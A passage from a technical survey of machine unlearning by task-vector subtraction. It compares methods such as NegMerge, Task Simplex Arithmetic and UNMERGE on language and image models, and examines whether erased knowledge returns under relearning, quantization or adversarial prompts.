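Lee and colleagues trained the reinforced model for ten passes over the forget set. The table compares subtraction to NPO with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained text, and to Who's Harry Potter (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which uses the same reinforced model but subtracts next-token probabilities instead of weights.

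| | Verbatim recall | Questions, forget set | Privacy leakage (%) | Questions, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News, task vector subtracted | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| News, NPO with penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| News, Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |
| Books, original model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
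| Books, retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books, task vector subtracted | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
| Books, NPO with penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Books, Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

Subtraction left the models practically unchanged. After the edit, the Books model still continued the novels almost word for word. On News, the edited model passed the test of retained ability, but so did the original model, so this result doesn't distinguish the two. The only visible forgetting was on questions about the novels, where the score fell by 7.0 points, less than a quarter of the drop needed to match the retrained model. This drop may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52.7 to 66.0 before the edit, 45.0 to 59.7 after).

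The results table in *MUSE* supports neither of two claims in its introduction: that task vectors are especially effective at removing memorised content, and that they sharply reduce retained ability. Both descriptions fit plain gradient ascent, which reduced verbatim recall and both question scores to zero on both collections.

Who's Harry Potter, which subtracts probabilities rather than weights, brought verbatim recall on Books down to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3, and kept most of the retained ability. The reinforced model must therefore contain usable information about the text, so overfitting alone can't explain why subtracting weights failed. Subtracting probabilities acts on exactly the words the reinforced model makes more likely in a given passage, while subtracting weights assumes that reversing the weight change also reverses the change in behaviour. But subtracting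 probabilities requires running two models for every token, one of which has learned the forget set better than the original had, and it left the answers to questions about the novels almost unchanged.

### Later comparisons

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, ran the procedure again, following the benchmark's implementation.

| | News, original | News, subtracted | Books, original | Books, subtracted |
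|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | 56.3 | 66.7 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| Questions, forget set | 63.7 | 62.5 | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| Privacy leakage (%) | −99.8 | −100 | −57.1 | −77.0 |
| Questions, retain set | 54.6 | 50.3 | 69.4 | 67.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method fails completely, because its scores stay nearly the same as the original model's. Two of the scores got worse. The edited News model reproduces the articles it was supposed to forget more accurately than before, by 10.5 points, which is more than one would expect from chance given the confidence intervals in *MUSE*. On Books, privacy leakage moved further from zero, so the novels became easier to identify as training data. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why subtracting the vector had these effects, which would be expected from adding it.

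Other papers also list a task-vector baseline, but they add less evidence than so many separate tests would. The scores in *RA²* (2026) are identical to those of Lee and colleagues, so they probably come from the 2024 paper. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives 56.258 for verbatim recall on News, 63.657 and 54.634 for the two sets of questions, and −99.811 for privacy. These match, to two decimals, the scores that Zhou and colleagues report for the unedited model. One of the two papers may have mislabelled a row, or the subtraction may have changed nothing.

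*Nullify* (2026) reports different News scores for subtraction, 59 on the forget-set questions and 48 on the retain-set questions, compared with 33 and 54 for its retrained model. Subtraction reduced some retained ability and still left most of the targeted knowledge in place. By the benchmark's definition, the privacy score of −100 means too little forgetting, though the paper describes it as overcorrection. The paper's own original model, before any unlearning, scores −98.71. *GUARD* (2025) notes that earlier work advises caution with privacy scores on News because the data depends on time. Verbatim recall supports the same conclusion about subtraction without relying on the privacy score.

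### How much depends on λ and training length

None of these comparisons includes scores for a range of λ values or training lengths, so the results show only that the standard settings fail, not that every setting does.

It isn't clear which λ Lee and colleagues used. Their formula subtracts the vector once, but in an appendix they list α = 512 as the selected value for both collections without saying where they apply α. For Who's Harry Potter, α multiplies the difference between the two models. A weight edit at 512 times normal strength should have destroyed the model unless the vector was tiny, but the edited model barely differs from the original. If the real coefficient was 1, or 1/512, the edit may have been too weak.

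Lee and colleagues chose each method's strength by comparing the edited model's retained ability with the retrained model's, but this rule also gives little guidance. On News, the edited model scored 55.8 and the retrained model 55.0, so the rule would have allowed a stronger edit. On Books, the original model scored below the retrained one before any unlearning, so the rule provides no sensible stopping point.

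Training length is just as uncertain. Ten passes over the News articles suggests heavy overfitting, but it amounts to only about 120 steps if each batch held 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, as in the paper's timing test. The CLIP recipe used 2,000 steps. Training for longer would lengthen the vector, but would also add more overfitting that has little to do with how the model first learned the text. Multiplying the current vector by a larger λ would show whether its length or its direction is the problem. If verbatim recall fell well before retained ability did, the direction would be good enough.

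The subtraction of a *Harry Potter* book from Phi-1.5, described earlier, is some evidence that this method can make a language model forget a particular text, although the edit affected the second book in the series almost as much.

### Repeated removal requests

Requests arrive one at a time, and a developer often can't save them up. Lee and colleagues give the example of two GDPR requests 31 days apart. Each has a 30-day deadline, so the developer has to complete the first before the second arrives. For request t, the developer trains the current model on the new forget set and subtracts again:

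θ_t = θ_{t−1} − λ(θ_rein,t − θ_{t−1})

After T requests, the model's weights have moved from their starting point by λ times the sum of T vectors. If the vectors are equally long, ten requests move the weights √10, or about 3.2, times as far as one when the vectors are at right angles, and ten times as far when they all point the same way. Real requests are often alike, for example when they cover blog posts from different users of one website, so the distance may well grow faster than the square root of the number of requests.

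*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of damage from repeated edits. Accumulative decline is the sum of the losses from each edit. Cascading degradation occurs when earlier edits partly erase material that later requests target. The model then gives that material a low probability p, so training on it produces large gradients, since the gradient of −log p is proportional to 1/p. The resulting vector is longer than one trained from the original model, so subtracting it with the same λ removes more than necessary.

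They demonstrated this with five successive requests on TOFU, using NPO with training on retained data. The model's probabilities for later forget sets fell before it was trained to forget them. At a similar level of forgetting, each request reduced general ability more when applied in sequence than when applied to the original model. The mechanism should also apply to subtraction, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

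Wuerkaixi and colleagues expect subtraction to over-forget less than gradient ascent, which increases a loss that has no upper limit. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, they prove that the training that produces a task vector converges and that gradient ascent does not. Convergence limits how far the reinforced model moves from the original, but the damage comes from moving in the opposite direction, where λ alone sets the distance.

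Results from other methods give a rough idea of how large the side effects might be. In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024), four requests to remove science questions lowered accuracy by 20% on one test of everyday knowledge and 30% on another, even with the two methods whose accuracy fell more slowly. Lee and colleagues also found that retained ability fell with each of four successive requests on News. Their introduction includes task vectors in that finding, but the published curves cover only gradient ascent, NPO and their variants.

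Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested repeated removal on books. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B once on ten titles from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and removed one title at a time. At each step they had the models continue 100-token openings from the current book, the books already removed and 100 books that should not be removed. Checking the earlier books matters because a new subtraction can partly reverse an old one if the two vectors point in opposing directions. They tested general ability separately.

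Dou and colleagues report that existing methods either did little to prevent copying or broke the model. They removed all ten books from Llama, but stopped after six with Mistral because many of the methods had broken the model by then. They measure success by low overlap with the original text and don't compare the result with a model retrained without the books. This measure suits a copyright claim about the model's output better than a privacy request, which also requires that nobody can tell the data was ever there. The pre-training data very likely also included *Pride and Prejudice* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, so even perfectly reversing the extra training would not remove all of the models' knowledge of them.

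## Building a better vector to subtract

Most of the subtraction results so far use one task vector per forget set, made with one set of training choices. With other choices, subtracting the vector can make the model forget much less. Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, made 30 vectors for each of the eight image tasks by fine-tuning CLIP with different amounts of distortion in the training images. On ViT-B/32, they report that accuracy on the target task after subtraction varied by up to 15 points depending on the fine-tuning settings. The settings that produced more forgetting also tended to lower ImageNet accuracy more.

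Finding a good vector by trial and error takes a lot of compute because each candidate needs its own search for the scaling coefficient λ. Testing 30 vectors at 20 values of λ each means evaluating 600 edited models.

A vector can be bad to subtract for two reasons. Write the vector from training run k as

τ_k = s + n_k

where s is the change that every run on the same data makes, and n_k is what depends on the settings and on chance. Combining several runs reduces n_k. But s itself may contain changes that the model needs for other tasks, and these remain however many runs one combines. NegMerge and Task Simplex Arithmetic reduce the first fault, and UNMERGE is aimed at the second.

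### NegMerge: keeping the entries that agree in sign

Kim and colleagues assume that a weight which every run moves in the same direction is one that the forget set controls. If the runs disagree about the direction, the settings probably decided it. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the forget set 10 to 30 times with different settings, and compute the task vectors.
2. For each weight, check whether all the vectors have the same sign.
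3. Where they do, take the average of the entries. Everywhere else, put zero.
4. Subtract the result, with one search for λ.

Here is the calculation for three vectors and three weights.

| Weight | τ_1 | τ_2 | τ_3 | Plain average | NegMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Second | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Third | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0 |

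If the original weights are (1.0, 2.0, 1.5) and λ is 0.5, the edited weights are (0.8, 2.15, 1.5). TIES, the merging method that uses the sign with the larger total magnitude, would have kept the two positive entries for the third weight.

The table gives average accuracy on the eight target tasks after subtraction. All the edits follow the 95% rule for ImageNet.

| Target accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
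|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1 | 55.5 | 65.2 |
| Best single vector | 23.6 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| Plain average | 22.5 | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| TIES | 26.2 | 23.8 | 22.7 |
| NegMerge | 20.8 | 19.2 | 17.3 |

NegMerge forgets 1.4 to 2.9 points more than the best single vector. That gain is small compared with a spread of up to 15 points, so the main benefit is not having to find the best vector. On ViT-L/14, the gain comes entirely from scenes (51.6% down to 43.6%) and one of the satellite datasets (17.0% down to 8.8%), while the other six tasks together got slightly worse. The improvement on scenes is still useful because ordinary subtraction had done worst there. A single linearized vector still does far better than 30 ordinary ones combined, reaching 8.9% on ViT-B/32.

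Kim and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/32 test with six other sets of fine-tuned models, varying the learning rate, weight decay and other settings. NegMerge beat the best single vector with every set, by 1.0 to 2.1 points, compared with 2.9 points in the main experiment.

### What sign agreement selects

NegMerge changes only 5–10% of the model's weights, or roughly 10–18% of those that fine-tuning could change, since nearly half were frozen. If the signs were random, all 30 vectors would have the same sign for only about one weight in 500 million, so the fine-tuning runs clearly have something in common.

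It's less clear that the other weights are unrelated to the forget set. Kim and colleagues tested this by subtracting only the entries with conflicting signs. This caused less forgetting than subtracting the agreeing entries, which they take as support for their assumption. But the conflicting entries alone still lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks from 48.1% to 27.0%, compared with 20.8% for the agreeing ones. The entries that NegMerge discards can therefore produce most of the forgetting on their own.

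The rule also gets stricter with every vector added. Suppose a weight matters and each run has a 90% chance of moving it the right way. Ten runs would all get it right 35% of the time, and thirty runs only 4% of the time. On the car-recognition task, accuracy after subtraction was 30.5% with five vectors, which is worse than the 29.0% from the best single vector. It was 26.0% with fifteen and 27.4% with thirty. The average over the eight tasks is less sensitive to the number of vectors. Kim and colleagues mention that the rule could accept partial agreement instead, but this would add another setting to tune.

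There is better evidence that the agreeing entries do less harm to other tasks. Adding the plain average of the texture vectors, instead of subtracting it, raised texture accuracy from 43.9% to 79.0% but cut ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 52.8%. Adding the NegMerge vector raised texture accuracy to 76.3% and cut ImageNet accuracy to 63.0%.

Sign agreement can't remove a fault that all the runs share. For example, thirty reinforced models trained on the same novel could agree in sign and still all miss the direction in which the original model learned it. Kim and colleagues expect the method to extend to language models, but they tested it only on images.

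### Task Simplex Arithmetic: averaging predictions over every mixture

In *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also find that fine-tuning settings strongly affect forgetting in image-text models. They add that forgetting is less effective where the predictions vary more. Averaging the predictions of several edited models reduces this variance and improves forgetting, but making many vectors and running many models takes a lot of computation.

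Their method gets an average over infinitely many models from a few vectors:

1. Fine-tune Q times with different settings, which gives vectors τ_1 to τ_Q.
2. Consider every mixture w_1τ_1 + … + w_Qτ_Q whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With three vectors the mixtures fill a triangle, and the general shape is called a simplex.
3. Treat all the mixtures as equally likely, and compute the average prediction of the corresponding models with a formula instead of drawing samples.

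The average of a model's predictions over infinitely many mixtures of two vectors can have a short formula. If the mixture is wτ_1 + (1 − w)τ_2 and the model's score for some answer is w², the average score over all values of w from 0 to 1 is ∫w² dw = 1/3. The model with w = 1/2 scores 1/4, so averaging the predictions gives a different result from averaging the weights.

A second-order expansion around the average vector τ̄ shows where the difference comes from. If f is the prediction and H describes its curvature in the weights, then

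average of f ≈ f(θ_pre − λτ̄) + λ²/(2Q(Q+1)) · Σ_i (τ_i − τ̄)ᵀ H (τ_i − τ̄)

If the network were exactly linear in its weights, H would be zero and the procedure would reduce to subtracting the plain average. Any advantage over the plain average therefore depends on curvature and on how much the vectors differ.

An average of predictions generally can't be written as one ordinary set of weights, so whoever uses it may have to keep the separate vectors, which come from training on the data to be forgotten. That matters little when removing an unwanted skill, but it would be awkward for a privacy request. Dong and colleagues report better unlearning across a range of datasets and scenarios.

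### UNMERGE: estimating the forget part layer by layer

UNMERGE, Tang and colleagues' method, which nearly matched retraining in the class-removal tests described earlier, needs no fine-tuning on the forget set. It starts from τ_m, the total change that the original training made to the weights, and searches for τ_F, the part due to the forget set.

As in the merging method that uses the span of a layer's inputs, the idea is that training changes a layer's weights along the directions of the inputs it sees. The procedure is as follows:

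1. Run the forget set and the retain set through the model, and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Find a small number of directions, between 5 and 128, that describe the forget inputs. They can be the directions in which these inputs vary most, or the directions that simple classifiers use to tell forget inputs from retain inputs. For the retain inputs, always take the directions of greatest variation.
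3. In each layer, find the τ_F that minimises the objective below.
4. Subtract λτ_F from the trained model, usually only in the last layers.

The objective is

‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + β‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

where P_F keeps only the part of an input that lies along the forget directions, and P_R does the same for the retain directions. The first term is small if the change left in the model no longer responds to forget inputs. The second is small if the piece to be subtracted doesn't respond to retain inputs. The third keeps that piece small in every direction. The numbers β and γ set how much the last two count.

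The exact solution shows how the terms trade off. If σ is the cosine between a forget direction and the retain directions, the method puts this fraction of the original change into τ_F:

1/(1 + γ + βσ²)

Suppose a unit responds to two directions, one that occurs only in pictures of trees (σ = 0) and one that trees share with everything else (σ = 1). Training changed its weights by (0.6, 0.8). With β = 5 and γ = 0.5, the method keeps fractions of 0.67 and 0.15 of these changes, which gives τ_F = (0.4, 0.12). Tang and colleagues used these values of β and γ with λ = 2.5 in one of their settings, so the edit subtracts (1.0, 0.31) and leaves a net change of (−0.4, 0.49).

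The change along the tree direction is now negative, although zero would be the best result if only the first term mattered. Tang and colleagues say a larger λ is needed because some forget-set information lies outside the few directions they keep. Their theory explains what the terms are for but doesn't predict which edit works best.

Most of the improvement comes from the retain penalty. Tang and colleagues compare the edited model with the retrained one on the forget, retain and test sets. They subtract each gap in accuracy from 1 and multiply the three results, so a perfect match scores 1. When they removed trees from a pre-trained ResNet-50, using the directions of greatest variation, the first term of the objective alone scored 0.480. Adding the retain penalty raised the score to 0.984. Adding the third term raised it only to 0.987, so that term could almost be left out.

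The edit works best near the end of the network. In the early layers, the forget directions lie almost entirely within the retain directions (an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0), presumably because edges and textures appear in every image. In the last block, the overlap falls to between 0.4 and 0.6. Leaving the early layers unedited improved retain and test accuracy by two to five points.

### Comparison with plain subtraction and NegMerge

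These are the scores for removing groups of classes from pre-trained ResNet-50 models, and the time each edit took on one H100 GPU. SalUn (Fan and colleagues, 2024) trains selected weights on wrong labels for the forget set. The projection method of Kodge and colleagues (2024) removes forget directions directly from the weights.

| | CIFAR-100, score | Seconds | Tiny ImageNet, score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
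| Plain subtraction | 0.858 | 4 | 0.789 | 18 |
| NegMerge, three vectors | 0.860 | 11 | 0.816 | 54 |
| SalUn | 0.937 | 112 | 0.844 | 671 |
| Projection | 0.962 | 8 | 0.819 | 22 |
| UNMERGE, directions of greatest variation | 0.985 | 8 | 0.964 | 71 |
| UNMERGE, classifier directions from clusters | 0.974 | 26 | 0.989 | 105 |

NegMerge hardly improves on plain subtraction here. The comparison isn't quite fair, since it uses three vectors instead of the 10 to 30 that NegMerge's designers recommend, and with only three, a quarter of all entries would agree in sign by chance. More vectors probably wouldn't close the gap, though. When Kim and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-10 with their full procedure, test accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 80.6% for the best single vector and 92.5% for retraining. That fits the view that the damage comes from s, the part all the runs share.

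UNMERGE's lead over projection is less certain. Over three repetitions on the tree classes with pre-trained models, projection scored 0.974 and UNMERGE scored 0.972 at best. UNMERGE was clearly ahead on Tiny ImageNet, and it also led on the tree classes in models trained from scratch (0.976 against 0.944).

The method can work nearly as well without the original task vector. Tang and colleagues replaced the base weights with zeros, so that τ_m became the trained weights. After they adjusted λ, the scores on trees were between 0.94 and 0.96, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 with the true base. Using the wrong base model, a different public version of ResNet-50, lowered the scores to between 0.06 and 0.47. Zeros are therefore the safer choice when it's unclear which checkpoint a model came from.

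They chose the settings for every method using the same score they report, and computing that score requires the retrained model, which nobody has in practice. For class removal, they suggest using the smallest λ that lowers accuracy on the forget set to 1%. This rule picked the best λ in the search in five of six tests on trees, but it was unreliable on Tiny ImageNet models trained from scratch.

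### Data and computation

| Method | Data | Training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | Forget set | One fine-tune, or many to find good settings | A λ search for each vector |
| NegMerge | Forget set | 10 to 30 fine-tunes | One λ search |
| Task Simplex Arithmetic | Forget set | One fine-tune for each of Q vectors | A formula for the average prediction |
| UNMERGE | Forget and retain sets | None | One or two passes over the data, and the base weights or zeros |

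A λ search under the 95% rule also needs examples of the control task.

Kim and colleagues say that NegMerge adds no computation, because people who search for good settings train all those models anyway. It cuts the 600 evaluations in such a search to 20, and merging 30 vectors took 37 seconds. But it takes 10 to 30 times as much training as producing a single vector and accepting the result. It can keep a running total and a record of the signs instead of storing all the models.

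UNMERGE takes less compute to run but needs the retain set, which a company may have deleted or may never have had if it downloaded the model. Once UNMERGE has the statistics of the retain inputs, it can reuse them for later requests.

### A first test on a language model

Tang and colleagues also tried UNMERGE on Llama 3.2 3B, using TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The goal was to make the model forget 20 of them, who were covered by 400 questions and answers.

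| | Forget quality (p-value) | Model utility | Probability of the forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.650 | 0.124 |
| NPO | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.601 | not reported |
| RMU | 0.094 | 0.633 | 0.037 |
| UNMERGE | 0.131 | 0.630 | 0.200 |

Neither UNMERGE nor RMU differs significantly from the retrained model at the usual 5% level, and the difference between their p-values means little. The result is still encouraging for UNMERGE, which needs no training and collects its statistics in 43 seconds. But the researchers tuned UNMERGE lightly using the retrained model, while they ran the other methods at their default settings. They also tested only one model and one forget set, and didn't include plain subtraction or NegMerge.

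They also had to change the method, because with the ordinary directions of greatest variation, the forget and retain inputs overlapped by about 0.9 and the edit made the model forget both sets. They got a selective edit only by removing the 1,024 strongest retain directions from the forget inputs. They then set the retain penalty to zero and λ to 64. Very little of the original change lies along the remaining directions, so the edit extrapolates along them rather than removing what fine-tuning added, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The answers in TOFU are also short invented facts, and removing them is a different problem from removing the novels and news articles that plain subtraction left almost intact.

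### Individual records

Tang and colleagues consider UNMERGE unable to unlearn randomly chosen records, and the objective explains why the edit changed almost nothing in their test. A random sample of the training images produces the same kinds of layer inputs as the rest, so its directions coincide with the retain directions and σ is close to 1 everywhere. A strong retain penalty then leaves almost nothing to subtract, while a weak one lets the edit damage the sample and the rest of the data alike. Developers can identify such requests before editing by measuring the overlap.

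Kim and colleagues report good results for forgetting random records, which seems to contradict this. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had to be forgotten, NegMerge's accuracies and privacy test score differed from the retrained model's by an average of 1.07 points, less than for any other method they tried. Their results for harder requests are much less favourable.

| Accuracy (%) | Retained images | Forgotten images | Test images |
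|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% to forget, retrained | 100.0 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% to forget, NegMerge | 99.2 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% to forget, retrained | 100.0 | 92.1 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% to forget, NegMerge | 96.8 | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10% to forget, retrained | 100.0 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10% to forget, NegMerge | 76.0 | 71.9 | 58.6 |

A retrained model is about as accurate on the forgotten images as on test images, because it has seen neither. On Tiny ImageNet, it is therefore 36 points more accurate on retained images than on forgotten ones. After NegMerge, that difference is only 4 points. The edit made the model worse at everything it had trained on, and the model still recognises the forgotten images 13 points better than unseen ones. With half of CIFAR-10 to forget, the difference between retained and forgotten images is 0.3 points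 after NegMerge and 7.9 after retraining. NegMerge is clearly selective only on the easiest request, where the difference is about half of what retraining gives. An average gap near 1 is easy to reach there because even an unedited model is within a few points of the retrained one.

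## Whether subtracted knowledge is gone or only suppressed

When a model scores low on a test of some knowledge straight after an edit, the edit may have removed the knowledge from the weights, or it may only have suppressed it, so that the model still stores the knowledge but no longer shows it in ordinary use. Only later tests can distinguish the two. Knowledge counts as suppressed if it returns after a change that couldn't have taught it, such as training on unrelated text. It counts as removed if no such change brings it back and the model needs as much teaching to relearn it as a model that never had it. A single test that brings the knowledge back is enough to show suppression, but no test can prove removal, because a stronger one may still bring the knowledge back.

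### Subtraction is exactly reversible

Take an edited model θ_new = θ_pre − λτ. Adding λτ back gives

θ_new + λτ = θ_pre

which is the original model, apart from rounding. In the two-weight example used to define task vectors, subtraction with λ = 0.5 gave (0.8, 2.15), and adding 0.5 × (0.4, −0.3) returns the weights to (1.0, 2.0). Subtraction therefore destroys nothing for anyone who holds the vector. A projection such as GLOSS is different, because it turns both (3, 4) and (3, 7) into (3, 0), and nobody can tell from (3, 0) which of the two it was.

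The fine-tuned copy that produced the vector is just as revealing. Anyone who has it and knows λ can calculate

θ_pre = (θ_new + λθ_ft) / (1 + λ)

A company that subtracts a vector to delete somebody's data would therefore also have to delete the vector, the fine-tuned copy and the original model.

People who have none of these can try to train an approximation. Suppose τ came from one step of gradient descent on the forget set, and someone now takes one step on the same data from the edited model. That step is

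−η∇ℒ(θ_pre − λτ) ≈ τ + ληHτ

with H as in the earlier expansions. The first term is the subtracted vector itself. The second makes the step longer if the loss curves upwards in that direction, so relearning may start faster than the original fine-tuning did. Real vectors come from thousands of steps, but Ilharco and colleagues found that their direction settles within the first few hundred.

Training on related data reproduces τ less accurately. If the resulting weight change has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with τ, then even with the best scaling, adding it leaves the model at √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of its previous distance from the original weights. The behaviour could still return long before the weights do, since many different weights give the right answers. Experiments are needed to find out how much training that takes.

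### Four kinds of test

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning: train the edited model briefly, then test facts that the training data didn't contain | The weights still held those facts | This amount of training doesn't bring them back, though more might |
| Reduced precision (quantization): store each weight with fewer bits | Ordinary compression undoes the edit | The edit survives this compression |
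| Slightly changed inputs: rephrase the questions or search for other inputs | The edit covered only some inputs | This search found nothing, though a better one might |
| Retrained model: compare the edited model with one trained without the forget set | The edit left traces, or went too far | These measurements can't tell the two models apart |

Any model learns facts when trained on them, so relearning the whole forget set is evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed if the edited model learns faster than a model retrained without that set. Training on unrelated data avoids this problem because it doesn't teach the facts again. In both tests, the edited model must have forgotten something before the new training, and it must still work, because a model that produces gibberish passes most tests of forgetting.

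### Subtracted image generators

The most direct evidence on task vectors comes from models that generate pictures from text. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tried to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps. They fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 30 pictures of a concept, using an empty caption so that the task vector would not depend on the concept's name, and then subtracted that vector. They then searched for a list of numbers that would bring the concept back when given to the model in place of a word.

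The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over ten objects. ESD and UCE, two other methods, mainly change how the model responds to the concept's name.

| Object recognised (%) | Original model | Task vector subtracted | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the object's name | 77.9 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Prompt with the learned word | not reported | 0.2 | 60.1 | 59.4 |

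ESD looks better than subtraction when the prompt contains the name, but the learned word undoes most of its effect. Subtraction seems to act on the concept itself. However, the 0.2% isn't a worst case, because the plain name worked better than the learned word. For French horns, the name still produced them 26.1% of the time, while the learned word never did. Since the search failed to find a word that worked as well as the name, it is weak evidence that no better input exists.

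Pham and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search on a small model that turns a list of eight numbers into an image of a handwritten digit. They removed the digit 0 by ordinary fine-tuning or by subtraction, then tried every input on grids of different sizes, the finest they mention having about 1.7 million inputs. Some inputs still produced a 0 with very high probability after fine-tuning, but the highest probability they found after subtraction was much lower at every grid size.

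Whether subtracted knowledge can be recovered depends on the scaling coefficient. With a moderate value, the edited Stable Diffusion no longer painted in Van Gogh's style when given his name, but a learned word brought the style back. Pham and colleagues therefore chose the coefficient by testing it against a varied set of up to 100 learned words. When they used fewer than five, a low coefficient looked sufficient but later failed. Higher coefficients resist recovery better but do more damage to unrelated pictures, so the team left some layers unedited to reduce this damage.

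In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran a wider set of tests on the same method, using ten objects and three art styles. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 paper.

| Concept recognised (%) | Task vector | Gradient ascent | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Learned word | 6.2 | 0.6 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
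| Prompt chosen to defeat the edit | 10.3 | 6.5 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| Extra noise while drawing, best of several tries | 11.0 | 2.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |
| Finishing a picture that the original model began (10 of 50 steps) | 6.1 | 3.2 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
| Filling in a masked part of a picture | 66.8 | 61.7 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 60.4 | 52.2 | 71.3 | 75.0 |

Subtraction holds up far better than ESD-x and UCE in most of these tests, but it lowers performance on unrelated concepts by 11 to 15 points. The exception is the test of filling in a masked part of an image. Given Van Gogh's *Starry Night* with a piece missing, the subtracted model painted a recognisable piece, although a learned word had failed to produce his style. The 66.8% overstates the recovery because the classifier scores the whole picture, including the unmasked part. Gradient ascent scores 61.7% even though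 little of what it fills in makes sense. A similarity score for the masked part alone is more informative. It was 29.5 for the original model, 25.9 after subtraction and 24.8 after gradient ascent. Some of the match may be copied from the surroundings, which also show the style. A model trained without Van Gogh would show how much, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, where the model steers away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, where it becomes unlikely to draw the concept under any guidance. They place task vectors closer to destruction, though *Starry Night* makes that classification less certain. None of these tests trained the edited model further to see whether it would relearn the concept, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on a subtracted model, for pictures or for text.

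### Subtracted language models

Reduced precision matters for language models because companies often store the weights in 4 or 8 bits to save memory. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) included subtraction in a test of 4-bit rounding, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and 400 TOFU questions about invented authors. After subtraction, the model's accuracy on the questions it should have forgotten was 0.621 before rounding and 0.618 after. The result can't show whether forgetting by subtraction lasts, because the edit hadn't made the model forget. Gradient ascent had made the model forget, but accuracy rose from 0.028 to 0.262 after rounding.

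The test has problems. Khan and Sohel simulated the rounding on the LoRA adapters, and every model's accuracy fell to exactly zero in the 8-bit version, including those that had forgotten nothing. A drop from 0.621 to zero means a model has lost its answers, which suggests a fault in the simulation, yet they conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless. When they applied real 4-bit compression to complete models, the forgotten answers didn't return.

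*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) suggests that methods such as task vectors may not be vulnerable to quantization, though they forget less to begin with. It offers this as a possibility, without a measurement. What rounding does to an edit depends on how large the weight changes are, and subtraction can make small ones too. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the distance between neighbouring values at N bits as

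s = max|W| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, the rounding step s is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. An edit that moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.30 disappears at 4 bits, because both values round to 0.3, but remains at 8 bits.

Small edits still survive rounding on average, though. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and the weights are spread evenly between them, a change of 0.02 moves about a fifth of the weights to the next value and leaves the rest alone, so the average change is still 0.02. DARE deliberately does much the same to added vectors, often with little loss. Forgetting must therefore be more sensitive to this noise than an ordinary skill is.

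*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that unlearning methods end in a narrow valley of the forgetting loss, where any small change to the weights brings the knowledge back. Subtraction doesn't minimise a forgetting loss, so there is no particular reason to expect it to end in such a valley. Forgetting by subtraction might therefore be more durable, but testing this requires a language model that has actually forgotten something through subtraction.

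### Relearning results for other unlearning methods

This part and the next cover methods other than task-vector subtraction. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.2 3B forget the answers to 100 questions about little-known history, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They counted an answer as remembered if the model gave it to any of several versions of the question, and the original model scored 76%. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU scrambles the activations on unwanted text, and JensUn, their own method, trains the model to reply "No idea".

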